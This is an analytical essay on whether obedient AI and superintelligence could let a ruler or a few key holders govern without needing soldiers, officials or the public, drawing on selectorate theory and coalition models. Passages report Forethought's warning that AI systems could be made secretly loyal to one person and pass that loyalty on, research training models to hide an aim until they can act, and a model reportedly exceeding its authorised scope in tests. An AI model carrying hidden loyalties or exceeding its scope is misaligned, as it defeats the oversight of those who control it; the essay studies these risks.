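Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that dictators' reliance on other people spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could let a leader replace those people with systems loyal only to him. He could later also replace the allies who helped him take power.

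*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same argument and cites *The Logic of Political Survival* for the claim that dictators need a coalition. It adds that human supporters can change their minds over the years, whereas a regime could keep replacing its AI systems with copies of one it trusted. In selectorate theory's terms, a force made up of these systems would need electricity and spare parts but no private goods, and no challenger could win it over with a better offer.

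A ruler could become less dependent on soldiers by automating only part of the army. A small automated force might protect him from a coup, much as the Saudi National Guard protects the royal family. But he would still have to worry about the remaining human units, and a general whose troops were loyal to him would keep some influence for as long as that was true.

Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, because governments and the public would probably want military systems to follow the law, and buyers would examine them closely. But a leader might insist on personal loyalty, or a government in a hurry might never decide what a system should do when the head of state gives an illegal order. Forethought recommends that military AI follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that governments buy it from several suppliers, and that no one person control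 enough of it to seize power.

An automated army's behavior would depend on whom or what it obeyed. A system that reliably obeyed a constitution could be harder to misuse than a human army, since nobody could bribe or frighten it, but one that reliably obeyed the president could be much easier to misuse. The people who chose between these designs would have some of the influence that generals have now.

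### Officials who never lose a file

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why governments would want to automate administration. AI can process far more information than human officials, work around the clock and apply a policy the same way in every town. A country that held back might also fall behind its rivals. The public could benefit too, through less petty corruption, lower crime and faster services.

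The same change would remove the people who can soften or obstruct a policy. A housing officer may give a family another month before evicting them, but an automated system would do this only if someone told it to. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that politicians would come to rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. Elections could continue while voters and their representatives understood less and less of what the government was doing.

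Autocrats could gain the most from replacing officials with an obedient AI, which would not run a ministry as a private fiefdom the way some Saudi princes did. But the AI might still not give them accurate information. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make autocrats' mistakes worse, because it learns from data that censorship and fear have already distorted. If farmers lie about the harvest and newspapers can't report hunger, an AI that combines their reports will also get the harvest wrong.

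A superintelligence might do better, for example by estimating the harvest from satellite images. But some things are hard to observe from outside, such as whether people who praise the ruler mean it. So even after dismissing most of his officials, the ruler might keep some human inspectors and informers, or allow a little free speech to find out what people think.

### The people who keep the machines running

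An obedient superintelligence would still need chips, electricity, cooling and repairs. Until robots could provide all of these, the ruler would depend on the people who provided them. Even a small group can be very powerful if nobody else can do its work.

In May 1974, loyalist workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government in which unionists shared power with Irish nationalists. Power station workers cut the electricity supply. The British army did not have enough technicians to run the stations without them, so arresting the strikers would not have restored power. The government collapsed within two weeks.

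Skilled workers can fail to remove a ruler even when they control most of the government's revenue. In December 2002, much of the staff of Venezuela's state oil company joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez, and oil production collapsed. Chávez kept the army's support and could survive a few months without the oil revenue. He dismissed about 18,000 employees, and although the company lost a great deal of expertise, he stayed in power for another decade.

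How long a ruler can wait would matter just as much with AI. If the operators of a power station walked out, a data centre could run short of electricity within days. If a foreign chip maker stopped deliveries, the ruler would have much longer to find another supplier or build his own factories, because the chips already installed would keep working for years.

Most countries would find it extremely hard to make their own advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Both rely on specialised suppliers in other countries. The ruler of a small state might therefore rent his AI from abroad. He could then no longer need his citizens but badly need to stay on good terms with a foreign government or company, which might or might not care how he treated his citizens.

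Robots could eventually do the mining, building and repairs. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a rough calculation of how quickly they might spread. In their example, a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. Because the robot can work almost all the time, it works about five times as many hours and produces $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it earns back its price in less than six months, and the owner can buy another.

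This assumes that the work stays just as valuable and that a robot can do it as well as a person, which no robot on sale in 2025 could. If robots became common, wages for that work would fall and each new robot would take longer to pay for itself. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. These figures suggest that human repair crews might not be needed for very long after good robots arrive, but they are little help in predicting when that will be.

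Some people might stay necessary because the ruler chose to rely on them. For example, he might not trust robots to maintain the computers that control all the other robots, and so employ human engineers to check those computers. The engineers would have leverage over him even if machines could do their work.

### Would AI make autocrats less secure?

Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people largely through threats, but they can't imprison software or frighten it into confessing. They also rely on loyalty to the nation or the party, which a machine can only simulate. AI systems can cross borders, so a government may be unable to shut out hostile ones. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and angry at the regime, which may have based its claim to rule on economic growth.

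Most of these arguments concern AI that doesn't do what its owners want. A ruler doesn't need to punish a system that reliably obeys him, and he may not care whether its loyalty is sincere. A machine without feelings could guard the palace forever if its designers had made it reliable, whereas even deeply loyal soldiers can change sides. Veitch doubts that designers can make such a machine, so his argument is a good reason not to assume that a superintelligence would obey. It is a weaker reason to think that a ruler with an obedient one would be insecure.

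His point about borders would still apply. A ruler whose own AI obeyed him perfectly might face attacks from other countries' AIs, and would probably need foreign allies or a very strong defence. The risk of revolt by angry, unemployed citizens is harder to assess, because losing their jobs would give them more to gain from one, but automated surveillance and policing would make it less likely to succeed.

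Carvalho reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Veitch. He accepts Acemoglu and Robinson's view that European elites shared power because they feared unrest, and adds that unrest disrupted their factories. AI could remove the threat to production by replacing workers, and it could make protest rarer through surveillance and endless personalised entertainment. He notes that even feudal lords lived among the people who worked for them, whereas rich people who no longer employed cooks, clerks or gardeners might lose touch with everyone else and feel less sympathy for them.

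Carvalho presents this as a worst case, not a forecast. It depends on several steps, some more convincing than others. Elites would probably depend less on workers if machines could do the work. It is much less certain that they would lose sympathy for people they no longer employed, since many people care about the poor in countries they have never visited.

There is some evidence that AI already helps autocrats deal with unrest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after protests and that the technology helped reduce later unrest. China has also exported it, often to other autocracies. These systems still depended on police officers to act on what the cameras found, so the research shows that AI can make repression more effective but not that it can replace the people who carry it out.

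### How far substitution had gone by late 2026

AI developers were quickly automating their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's products and systems in May. In September it said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it has a commercial interest in showing that AI works.

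Outside checks suggest that people were still important. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to the news site Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its systems completed successfully had needed human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

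Drago and Laine's first stage may have begun in the wider economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than among their peers, but they found no widespread loss of jobs. Rich countries still got most of their revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, so no government was close to funding itself from AI.

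Governments had gone further in policing and war, but mostly by giving people better tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The systems included number-plate readers in the United States, police vans with facial recognition in Britain and a platform that combines personal data for the police in China's Xinjiang region. In both democracies and autocracies, Sania and colleagues found features that could support authoritarian practices, including weak regulation and human checks that users largely ignored.

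Those weak checks matter because a person can keep a job but stop exercising judgement in it. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers who used Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts had to check each target independently. If the report is right, the officers could still have refused to approve an attack, but the system had made them much less likely to do so.

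Officials in Amsterdam tested a system called SlimmeCheck, which picked out welfare applications for investigation, and used their power to reject it after a trial showed that it was still biased.

Drones have replaced some soldiers at the front, but many people are still needed to run them. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only drones and ground robots. Soldiers operated these machines remotely, and others had to plan the attack and prepare the equipment. They could have refused to take part, just as infantry could.

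The staff of AI companies also had some influence because their employers needed them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI-company employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, in an essay with a similar title, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. The letter may not have caused this, but staff have forced companies to change course before. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees objected to a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company let the contract expire. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

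Companies don't always give in to employee protests. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. If AI comes to do most of the research at these companies, threatening to resign will be much less effective, so employees who want to influence how their employers use AI may have only a limited time to do it.

None of the systems in use in 2026 was an obedient superintelligence. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with systems like that would no longer have to fear soldiers refusing his orders, but the systems might act without orders.

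## How few people could share control, and what would hold them together?

If obedient machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would still depend on the key holders, the people whose consent he needs to command the superintelligence or who can take it away from him. There might be ten of them or only one or two, and in the extreme case the ruler would hold the only key himself.

### Who could hold a key

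Some key holders would have the authority to give orders. Forethought thinks that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to use advanced AI in a coup, largely because they already have this kind of authority. Engineers who train new versions of the system or manage access to it could change it or switch it off. The people who run its data centres and power supply could also stop it.

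These people don't all have the same power. An engineer might be able to make the machine obey someone else, while the manager of a data centre can probably only shut it down. Even that power depends on how many data centres the system needs. If it needs three at once, each manager has a veto, but if any one of the three can run it alone, a manager who refuses only forces the ruler to move the work to another.

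The number of key holders therefore depends on how people arrange command as well as on the technology. The same machine could take orders from a president, from any three members of a committee of seven, or only from a whole cabinet acting together. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, already applies a rule like the second to a cryptographic key that protects the domain name system. Its staff can use the key only if at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site take part.

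By contrast, the American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's approval, but people still have to pass on the order and carry it out. During Richard Nixon's last weeks in office in 1974, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the president. Schlesinger had no legal power to block a launch. He could hope to delay one only because the order had to pass through officers, and machines that obeyed the president directly would have removed that safeguard.

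A formal key may also be worthless if the AI systems it controls are secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could replace his staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including systems the company sold to the army. A committee of seven might then believe it controlled an army that really answered to one man. Researchers have trained models to hide an aim until they can act on it, though only as a demonstration.

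### Ten key holders and their possible replacements

Key holders can demand more when they are hard to replace, and the selectorate model can be used to estimate how much more. Suppose a ruler needs ten key holders and, as before, each unit of public goods costs 1,000 and δ is 0.5. The table applies the earlier formula to revenue of $1 billion and varies only the number of people from whom the ruler could choose those ten. The figures are new calculations from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's published model, not results they report.

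| People to choose from | Ruler keeps | Public goods | Private goods per key holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 0.06% | $25 million |
| 12 | 26% | 0.54% | $73 million |
| 10 | Nothing | 0.99% | $99 million |

When there are a million candidates for ten key positions, a key holder who helps a challenger has almost no chance of a lasting place under him, so she accepts a modest reward. With only twelve candidates, her chance is ten in twelve, and the ruler has to pay nearly three times as much to keep her. If nobody else can do the job, she is sure of her place whoever rules, so the ruler has to match everything a challenger could offer and keeps nothing for himself.

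Irreplaceable key holders can therefore discipline a ruler very effectively, but they get almost all the benefit. Private goods are still a much cheaper way to please so few people, so even in the last row the ruler spends $9.9 million on public goods, compared with $993 million when the ruler needs half a million supporters.

A small share could still be a lot of money if AI made the state much richer. If revenue grew a thousandfold, 0.99 per cent would be $9.9 billion, about ten times what the ruler with half a million supporters spends in the original example. The share would also rise to about 9 per cent if public goods became ten times cheaper relative to private ones. The public might then live better than it does now, but it would have no power over the ruler and no way to claim more.

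The Gulf's ruling families are probably the closest real example of key holders who are hard to replace, because only relatives can fill some of the most important posts. Gulf citizens receive far more than these calculations imply, perhaps because their rulers also fear revolt. This version of the model leaves out revolt because automated forces might make it hopeless.

The results in the bottom two rows also depend on what happens in a deadlock. In the model, one defection to a challenger brings the ruler down. But if a challenger needs ten of twelve candidates, a ruler who keeps three of them loyal can stop him from taking control of the machine. If the machine stops whenever nobody has ten keys, the ruler can't use it either, and each key holder has a strong bargaining position. If it keeps following its last orders, a deadlock favors the ruler, and he may need only three loyal candidates,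 or only one if there are exactly ten candidates.

Key holders also have less reason to be loyal to a ruler who may soon die, because he can't reward them after his death. In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (2018), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that rulers with small coalitions are much more likely to lose power as death from a chronic illness approaches. They point to the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, who were both sick and whose supporters did little to stop mass protests. In the example with a million candidates, a ruler could keep about 55 per cent of revenue instead of 75 if his supporters gave him only an even chance of being there to honour his long-term promises.

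### A ruler who needs nobody

A ruler with a single key holder still has to pay her enough that she won't help a challenger. If replacements are plentiful, he keeps about 75 per cent of revenue, the same share as with ten key holders. If she is irreplaceable, he keeps nothing, because the challenger would offer her nearly everything.

The model no longer applies at W = 0. The formula still gives 75 per cent, but that would mean the ruler spends a quarter of his revenue on supporters who don't exist. The percentages come from the survival condition, which disappears if nobody can defect. The ruler can then do as he likes with all the revenue.

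The theory therefore can't predict that a sole commander would neglect the public. It predicts that a ruler with ten supporters will spend very little on public goods because he has to spend the money on those ten people. A sole commander doesn't have to spend it on anyone, so whether he built hospitals for the whole country or let people starve would depend on what he wanted, and neither choice would affect his hold on power.

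Even Stalin needed guards, policemen and officials. To rule without depending on anyone, a sole commander would have to do without such people, be safe from revolt and foreign attack, and be the only person able to change the machine or shut it down. His death would normally give others a chance to take control, but Forethought warns that a ruler could order AI systems to keep pursuing his goals far into the future.

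### Why three might last when four would not

A group of key holders might shrink, because those who remove a colleague can share that colleague's power and income. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) study when such a group will purge some of its members. In their model, any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can remove the rest, but they can't promise not to turn on one another afterwards. Before joining a purge, each member therefore considers whether she would survive the next one.

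Suppose the members have almost equal power, with just enough difference to break a tie. Two people can't share control for long, because the slightly stronger one can remove the other. Among three people, any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to join in, and all three stay. Among four people, any three can safely remove the fourth, because a group of three is stable.

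Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call a group self-enforcing if no part of it is both strong enough to take over and safe from a further purge. Groups of seven and fifteen are self-enforcing, while groups of five and six shrink to three. Ten key holders with nearly equal power would remove three members and stop at seven.

Even the strongest member can be removed. Suppose three people have power of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of those two would then remove the other, so the three stay together. If a fourth person has power of 10, the others have 12 between them and can remove him. They have good reason to, because in any smaller group that included him, he would be strong enough to remove everyone else.

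These results depend heavily on the rules. If two members had exactly equal power and neither could break a tie, a group of two would be stable. A group of three would then be unstable, because any two members could safely remove the third. If removing anyone required everyone's consent, a group of any size would be stable. The designers of a command system could choose such a rule and have the machine enforce it, which is much harder to do with an army. The rule would protect key holders only as long as none of them could change it alone.

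The model also takes each person's power as given, but members of a ruling group can become stronger over time. During Lenin's final illness, Joseph Stalin, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev allied to stop Leon Trotsky from succeeding him. They weakened Trotsky, but Stalin controlled party appointments and used them to build a following. By the end of 1927 the party had expelled Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in 1936 Stalin had them executed. Key holders would face a similar danger if one of them were in charge of training the next version of the machine.

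### Would a threat of rebellion still work?

In most dictatorships, the ruler's allies keep their share of power because they could rebel if he broke his promises. *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) argues that parties, legislatures and councils make power-sharing more stable by letting allies see what the ruler is doing. Without these institutions, a minister whose payments stop may not know whether the treasury is empty or the ruler is cheating, and might rebel against a ruler who has done nothing wrong. But the institutions work only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

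An earlier version of the paper, by Boix and Svolik (2009), sets out the balance of power that this requires. Suppose a ruler needs 60 per cent of the power in a country to stay in office and controls 30 per cent himself. He has to find allies who control another 30 per cent. If automated forces raise his share to 65 per cent, he needs no allies.

Well before that point, the threat may be too weak to protect the allies. In the model, an ally who stays loyal gets the ruler's reward if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. An ally who rebels gets what the challenger offers, minus a punishment if the rebellion fails. Allies have slightly different information about the offer, so none of them can be sure how many others will rebel.

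Suppose the ruler's reward is worth 10, the punishment costs 20, and a rebellion succeeds if more than half the allies join. An undecided ally doesn't know how many others will join, so she sees an even chance of failure. Loyalty is worth 5 to her on average, and rebellion is worth the challenger's offer minus 10, so she rebels if the offer is above 15. If the ruler stops paying her, loyalty is worth nothing and she rebels if the offer is above 10. A challenger who offers 12 can therefore bring down a ruler only if the ruler has stopped paying his allies.

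Now suppose the ruler has enough automated guards that a rebellion needs more than 90 per cent of the allies. The expected punishment rises to 18, so nobody accepts an offer of 12, even if the ruler pays them nothing. The allies may still have titles and attend council meetings, but they can't make him share anything.

Boix and Svolik have some evidence for the general argument. Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party, and rulers who had them lasted longer and coped better with economic downturns. How common legislatures were also changed, as the theory predicts, when conditions shifted power between rulers and their allies. But Boix and Svolik infer these shifts from indirect signs, such as how far a country relied on a few exports, so their tests can't show how much force any particular ruler's allies could have used.

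Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, adds that a ruler can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense. They may threaten a coup to stop him, but if they wait too long, he may become too strong to remove. Svolik's later book (2012) uses China as an example of a dictatorship with regular changes of leader. But in 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. Rules that restrain a ruler can disappear quickly once his colleagues cannot or will not defend them.

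Rulers who came to power through rebellion often have colleagues who can defend rules for sharing power. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that rebel leaders have to let their commanders control troops in order to win a long war. Afterwards these comrades trust one another enough to share power peacefully, and their regimes tend to be very durable. A leader who won power with obedient machines wouldn't have needed to let anyone else command them, so he might have no armed comrades to restrain him.

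If one person commands all the force, rebellion probably stops being a threat. A working veto over the superintelligence could replace rebellion as a check on the ruler, and one person could use it alone. Generals who want to remove a ruler have to trust one another and risk a battle, but if ten people hold keys and the superintelligence needs all ten to run, any one of them can stop it. That person could also use the veto to extort the others, so a group might prefer to require only seven of the ten keys.

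A veto is useful only if the ruler can't use the machine against the people who hold the veto. Suppose he needs ten people's keys to start a war but can direct the police robots alone. He can arrest a key holder's children and demand her key. To protect her, the veto has to cover orders to arrest or threaten key holders, changes to the machine, and changes to the list of key holders. The other key holders also have to be willing to use their vetoes when the ruler threatens only one of them.

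### One commander, a handful or many rivals?

Whether one person or a handful ends up in control probably depends on when machines can replace people. A leader trying to seize power will usually need allies at first, perhaps a few generals and the head of an AI company. While he needs them, they can insist on keys of their own. If they wait until machines have replaced their troops and staff, they will have little left to bargain with.

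This is a good reason to doubt that a handful of people could share control for long by relying on friendship or promises, but a weaker reason to expect a single ruler in every case. Allies can foresee the danger, as the members of a self-enforcing coalition do, and they may know enough about the superintelligence to make their vetoes hard to remove. No one has tried to share command of anything like a superintelligence, so history is little help in estimating how often they would succeed.

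Some evidence suggests that the public does better when an autocrat has to share power, but it doesn't distinguish one ruler from ten. Marginal Revolution's *Personalism and the returns to democracy* (2025) reports research on economic growth that used six measures of personal rule. Where autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the difference was concentrated in personalist regimes. But the researchers defined these as regimes where power belongs to one person or a small elite, so ten key holders might well count as personal rule too. The growth they measured also came from economies that ran on human work.

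Rivalry between states and companies could preserve many centres of power. Several companies and more than one country can already build advanced AI, and a ruler whose AI obeys him may not be able to defeat everyone else's. Forethought thinks the danger of a coup is much greater if one project is far ahead, but still serious if several are level. It also warns that very fast progress could let one country dominate all the others.

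Even if many centres of power survive, each may have a single ruler who needs no one's support at home. Rivalry between rulers once helped merchants who could move their wealth, and it might help ordinary people who could move abroad, but only if another ruler wanted to let them in. Rivalry can also push a government to put its forces under a single command so that it can react faster.

Several separate forces within the same country would do more to restrain its ruler. If the army, the police and a few regional governments each controlled their own machines, he would have to bargain with all of them or risk a civil war. Buying the machines from different companies would not be enough if they all obeyed him. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so someone who controlled part of the automated forces might still seize power if the rest were slow to intervene.

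## What reasons would rulers who need no one have to govern for the public?

A ruler who no longer needed anyone's support could still have reasons to look after people. Their work might make him richer, or he might worry that they would rebel. He might want a strong population to compete with other states, or he might wish people well. Most of these reasons weaken as machines replace people, and goodwill depends entirely on the ruler's character.

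### A share in what people produce

Olson (1993) explains in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* why even a thief can have reason to provide public goods. His examples include the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Roving bandits take everything, so people have little reason to produce anything, but a bandit who settles down and takes only part of what people earn leaves them a reason to work. He also gains from anything that helps them produce more.

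Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest. Its size is the share of any extra national income that reaches the ruler. If he collects a third, he recovers a dollar spent on roads only if it raises national income by at least three dollars. In general, a ruler who collects a share t stops spending when another dollar would add less than 1/t dollars to national income. The public would still gain from more spending, but he wouldn't. McGuire and Olson show in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that the same stake limits how much he takes, because very high taxes discourage work.

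McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, describes a king who keeps power indefinitely at no expense. He still provides public goods, but only because he profits from what his subjects produce. So the sole commander of a superintelligence would have a selfish reason to govern well as long as people's work added enough to his income.

That reason could disappear well before people's work became worthless. Suppose a training programme costs $1 billion and raises people's output by $6 billion. A ruler who collects a third of the extra output gets $2 billion back, so he pays for the programme. If competition from machines reduces the extra output to $2.4 billion, he gets back only $800 million and cancels the programme, even though it would still produce more than twice what it costs.

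A ruler who commands a superintelligence would keep paying for some public goods because his machines need them. Data centres need flood defences and a reliable electricity supply, which would also benefit people living nearby. But machines have little use for clinics or primary schools. The ruler would also have less reason to limit what he takes, because obedient machines would keep working even if he took everything they produced, whereas workers may give up.

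Olson compares the autocrat to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water. A rancher who could make beef without cattle might stop watering them and find another use for the pasture. Olson also notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. Drago and Laine cite researcher Matthew Barnett's argument that AI could push wages below what people need to survive. If a machine can do a day's work for $1 and a person needs $3 worth of food to do the same work, the person is still useful but can't earn enough to eat.

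In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) is more optimistic, even about a superintelligence that obeys nobody and cares nothing for people. If people could flee to a rival AI, the superintelligence would have to limit what it took from them. If they couldn't leave but it was patient, it would leave them enough to keep them producing. If it had no lasting stake in them, they could produce only what they needed to live on unless it paid them in advance.

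The same incentives could restrain a human ruler with obedient machines, but only if people produced something that the machines couldn't supply for less. In Thompson's main example, humans own zinc that the AI wants. A ruler whose robots could mine zinc would have no reason to buy it from people or worry that they might stop producing it.

### Would he still fear a revolt?

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, taking part in a revolt lowers each participant's payoff by 7. By their formulas, a person could gain at most about 50 from a successful revolt, when the ruler provides no public goods. If automated forces kept the chance of success below about 14 per cent, people would therefore not revolt however badly the ruler treated them.

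AI could also make the state far richer and so give people more to gain from a revolt. If the gain were ten times as large, the forces would have to keep the revolt's chance of success below 1.4 per cent. A superintelligence might manage that, but a ruler with a less capable system could still have good reason to keep the public content.

He might also fear an assassin, or a small group with a dangerous virus, even if he no longer feared crowds. That fear could persuade him to provide welfare, especially if it was cheap, but it could equally persuade him to watch everyone constantly or to drive out groups he distrusted, as Kuwait did with most of its Palestinians. He would have even less reason than Kuwait to let such groups stay, because he would have no use for their work.

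### What competition between states rewards

Competition has sometimes pushed rulers to spread power and sometimes to concentrate it. Drago and Laine describe how bronze weapons helped small elites dominate the battlefield, because bronze was scarce. Iron later allowed rulers to arm much larger armies, and power became less concentrated. Educated workers gave industrial states an advantage. If machines did the work and the fighting, a state might gain more from building data centres than from running schools.

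Drago and Laine also warn that a state that taxed AI to give everyone a basic income could fall behind its rivals. How far it fell behind would depend on how it set the payments. Suppose two automated economies start at the same size and double every year if they reinvest everything. One state spends a tenth of its output on its people each year, so its economy grows by 90 per cent a year. After ten years, it is about 60 per cent as large as its rival. If the state instead spends a fixed amount each year, equal to a tenth of its first-year output, its economy ends up about 90 per cent as large.

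If the economy grew very fast, a ruler could therefore keep people at a fixed, comfortable standard of living without falling far behind his rivals. Giving them a constant share of the growing wealth would cost him much more. If he expected a war, even the smaller disadvantage might worry him, and he might cut welfare.

Rivalry can also help people who are able to leave. Thompson argues that rival governments want people who flee because those people produce things. If their work were worth nothing, they would need a government willing to take them in out of kindness. Foreign governments could also press a ruler to treat people better, as outsiders pressed Qatar over its treatment of migrant workers, but only if those governments were powerful enough and cared.

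### Generosity when it costs little

The selectorate model suggests that wealth alone might not lead a ruler to provide for the public, even if machines made him so rich that he could make everyone comfortable and hardly notice the expense. In the earlier example, the revenue of a ruler who needs ten supporters would have to grow about 1,580-fold before he spent as much on public goods as a ruler who needs 500,000. This figure is a new calculation from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's published model. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in less than 11 years, but one that grew by 3 per cent a year would take about 250.

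The result is very sensitive to the cost of public goods. If AI made them ten times cheaper relative to private goods, the ruler with ten supporters would provide about 100 times as many units as before. His revenue would then have to grow only about 15-fold for him to provide as many units as the ruler with 500,000 supporters originally did.

Both calculations assume the ruler gives the public only what he must to keep his supporters loyal. An altruistic ruler could give much more, since he keeps about three-quarters of the revenue and can spend it as he likes. Suppose a country of 50 million people has an AI income of $100 trillion a year, somewhat less than the world economy produced in 2025. One per cent of that would give every person $20,000 a year, and the ruler would only have to care about them a little to spend it on them.

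This is probably the best reason for optimism about a sole commander, but his other wishes might outweigh a slight concern for people. Olson points out that an autocrat's spending isn't limited by how much he can eat or wear, because his most expensive appetites are usually for military power, prestige and territory. Soviet dictators spent a large part of their country's output on these. A ruler who wanted to colonise other planets could always find a use for another 1 per cent. He might also want the land people lived on, which AI can't make abundant as easily as other goods.

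A ruler's ideology could lead him to be generous or to do terrible harm. Mao Zedong wanted China to become strong and communist, and the famine that followed his Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan gave up power voluntarily. He planned a move to parliamentary democracy that many of his subjects had not asked for and abdicated in 2006, and the country held its first general election in 2008. But a ruler can care sincerely about his people and still take a narrow view of who they are. In the early 1990s, under the same king, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were forced out of Bhutan.

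The wish for esteem is just as unpredictable. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan until 2006, put up a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun, and in 2005 he reportedly ordered the closure of hospitals outside the capital. A ruler who wanted honest admiration would have a reason to govern well and let people criticise him, because praise means little when criticism is dangerous. But many autocrats seem satisfied with flattery, and an obedient AI could supply as much as they wanted.

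How someone comes to command a superintelligence alone also matters. A person who cared about others might be more willing to share control, while a ruthless one might be better at removing allies. Drago and Laine warn that people often seek power for public-spirited reasons and then use it for themselves. However, a fairly ordinary politician might be in charge of the leading country at the right moment, or someone might take control to stop a worse person from doing so. Nobody has ever held this kind of power, so there is little evidence on how a typical person would use it. Even if most people would use it generously, everyone's future would depend on the one person who held it.

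### When nobody can remove him

A generous ruler might change, or leave power to someone worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a generous ruler turns cruel or is replaced by a cruel one. If nobody can remove a cruel ruler, the chance of having one after 50 years is 64 per cent. If people can replace him with a generous one after four years on average, the chance of having a cruel ruler at any given time is only about 7 per cent. People therefore need a way to remove bad rulers even when the current one is very good.

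An obedient superintelligence could let a ruler bind himself more firmly than any king could. He could order it to give everyone an income and to ignore any later order to stop, even from him or his heirs. This might be more reliable than a constitution, which needs people to enforce it. But he would have to want to give up that power, and nobody could correct the order if it proved to be a mistake. If he kept a way to cancel it, the public would again depend on his goodwill.

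### Welfare without a voice

People can have a high standard of living and no say in government, as many Gulf citizens do. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that such people aren't free, because one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's life as he pleases, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only because the master allows it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this view to a superintelligent AI that governs people. Even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate them if they had no effective way to challenge its decisions. The same would be true of a human ruler with an obedient superintelligence, even if he used it only to cure diseases and build houses.

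Someone who cares mainly about welfare could reply that it is better to be a healthy subject of a generous ruler than a poor voter in a badly run democracy. Rost discusses a theory by the philosopher Joseph Raz that partly supports this reply. Raz thinks an authority can be legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People need to be able to judge the authority's record, even if they don't understand how it reaches its decisions. To be legitimate, even a generous ruler would therefore have to let people find out how well his policies were working.

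Political voice also protects welfare. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that functioning democracies with a free press don't have major famines, because their governments come under pressure to act. A superintelligence might detect a food shortage without newspapers, but it would be less able to replace public debate about questions with no correct technical answer, such as whether to flood a valley for a reservoir or how much religion to teach in schools.

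### Building dependence into the machines

Laws or the design of the machines might still make a ruler need people's consent even if he no longer needs their work. The table sets out four ways to require that consent, or at least to give people a claim on what the machines produce.

| Proposal | Who could undo it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Command that requires several people's consent | The people who hold the keys, or anyone who can bypass them | A rule, enforced by the machine, that all of them must agree to changes |
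| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Whoever can retrain it or change the law | Outside audits, divided control of training, laws that are hard to amend |
| Public ownership or dividends | Whoever controls the fund or the courts | Voters and judges, while the government obeys them |
| Taxes on AI use | The government that collects them | Its own need for revenue, though it could stop spending the money on people |

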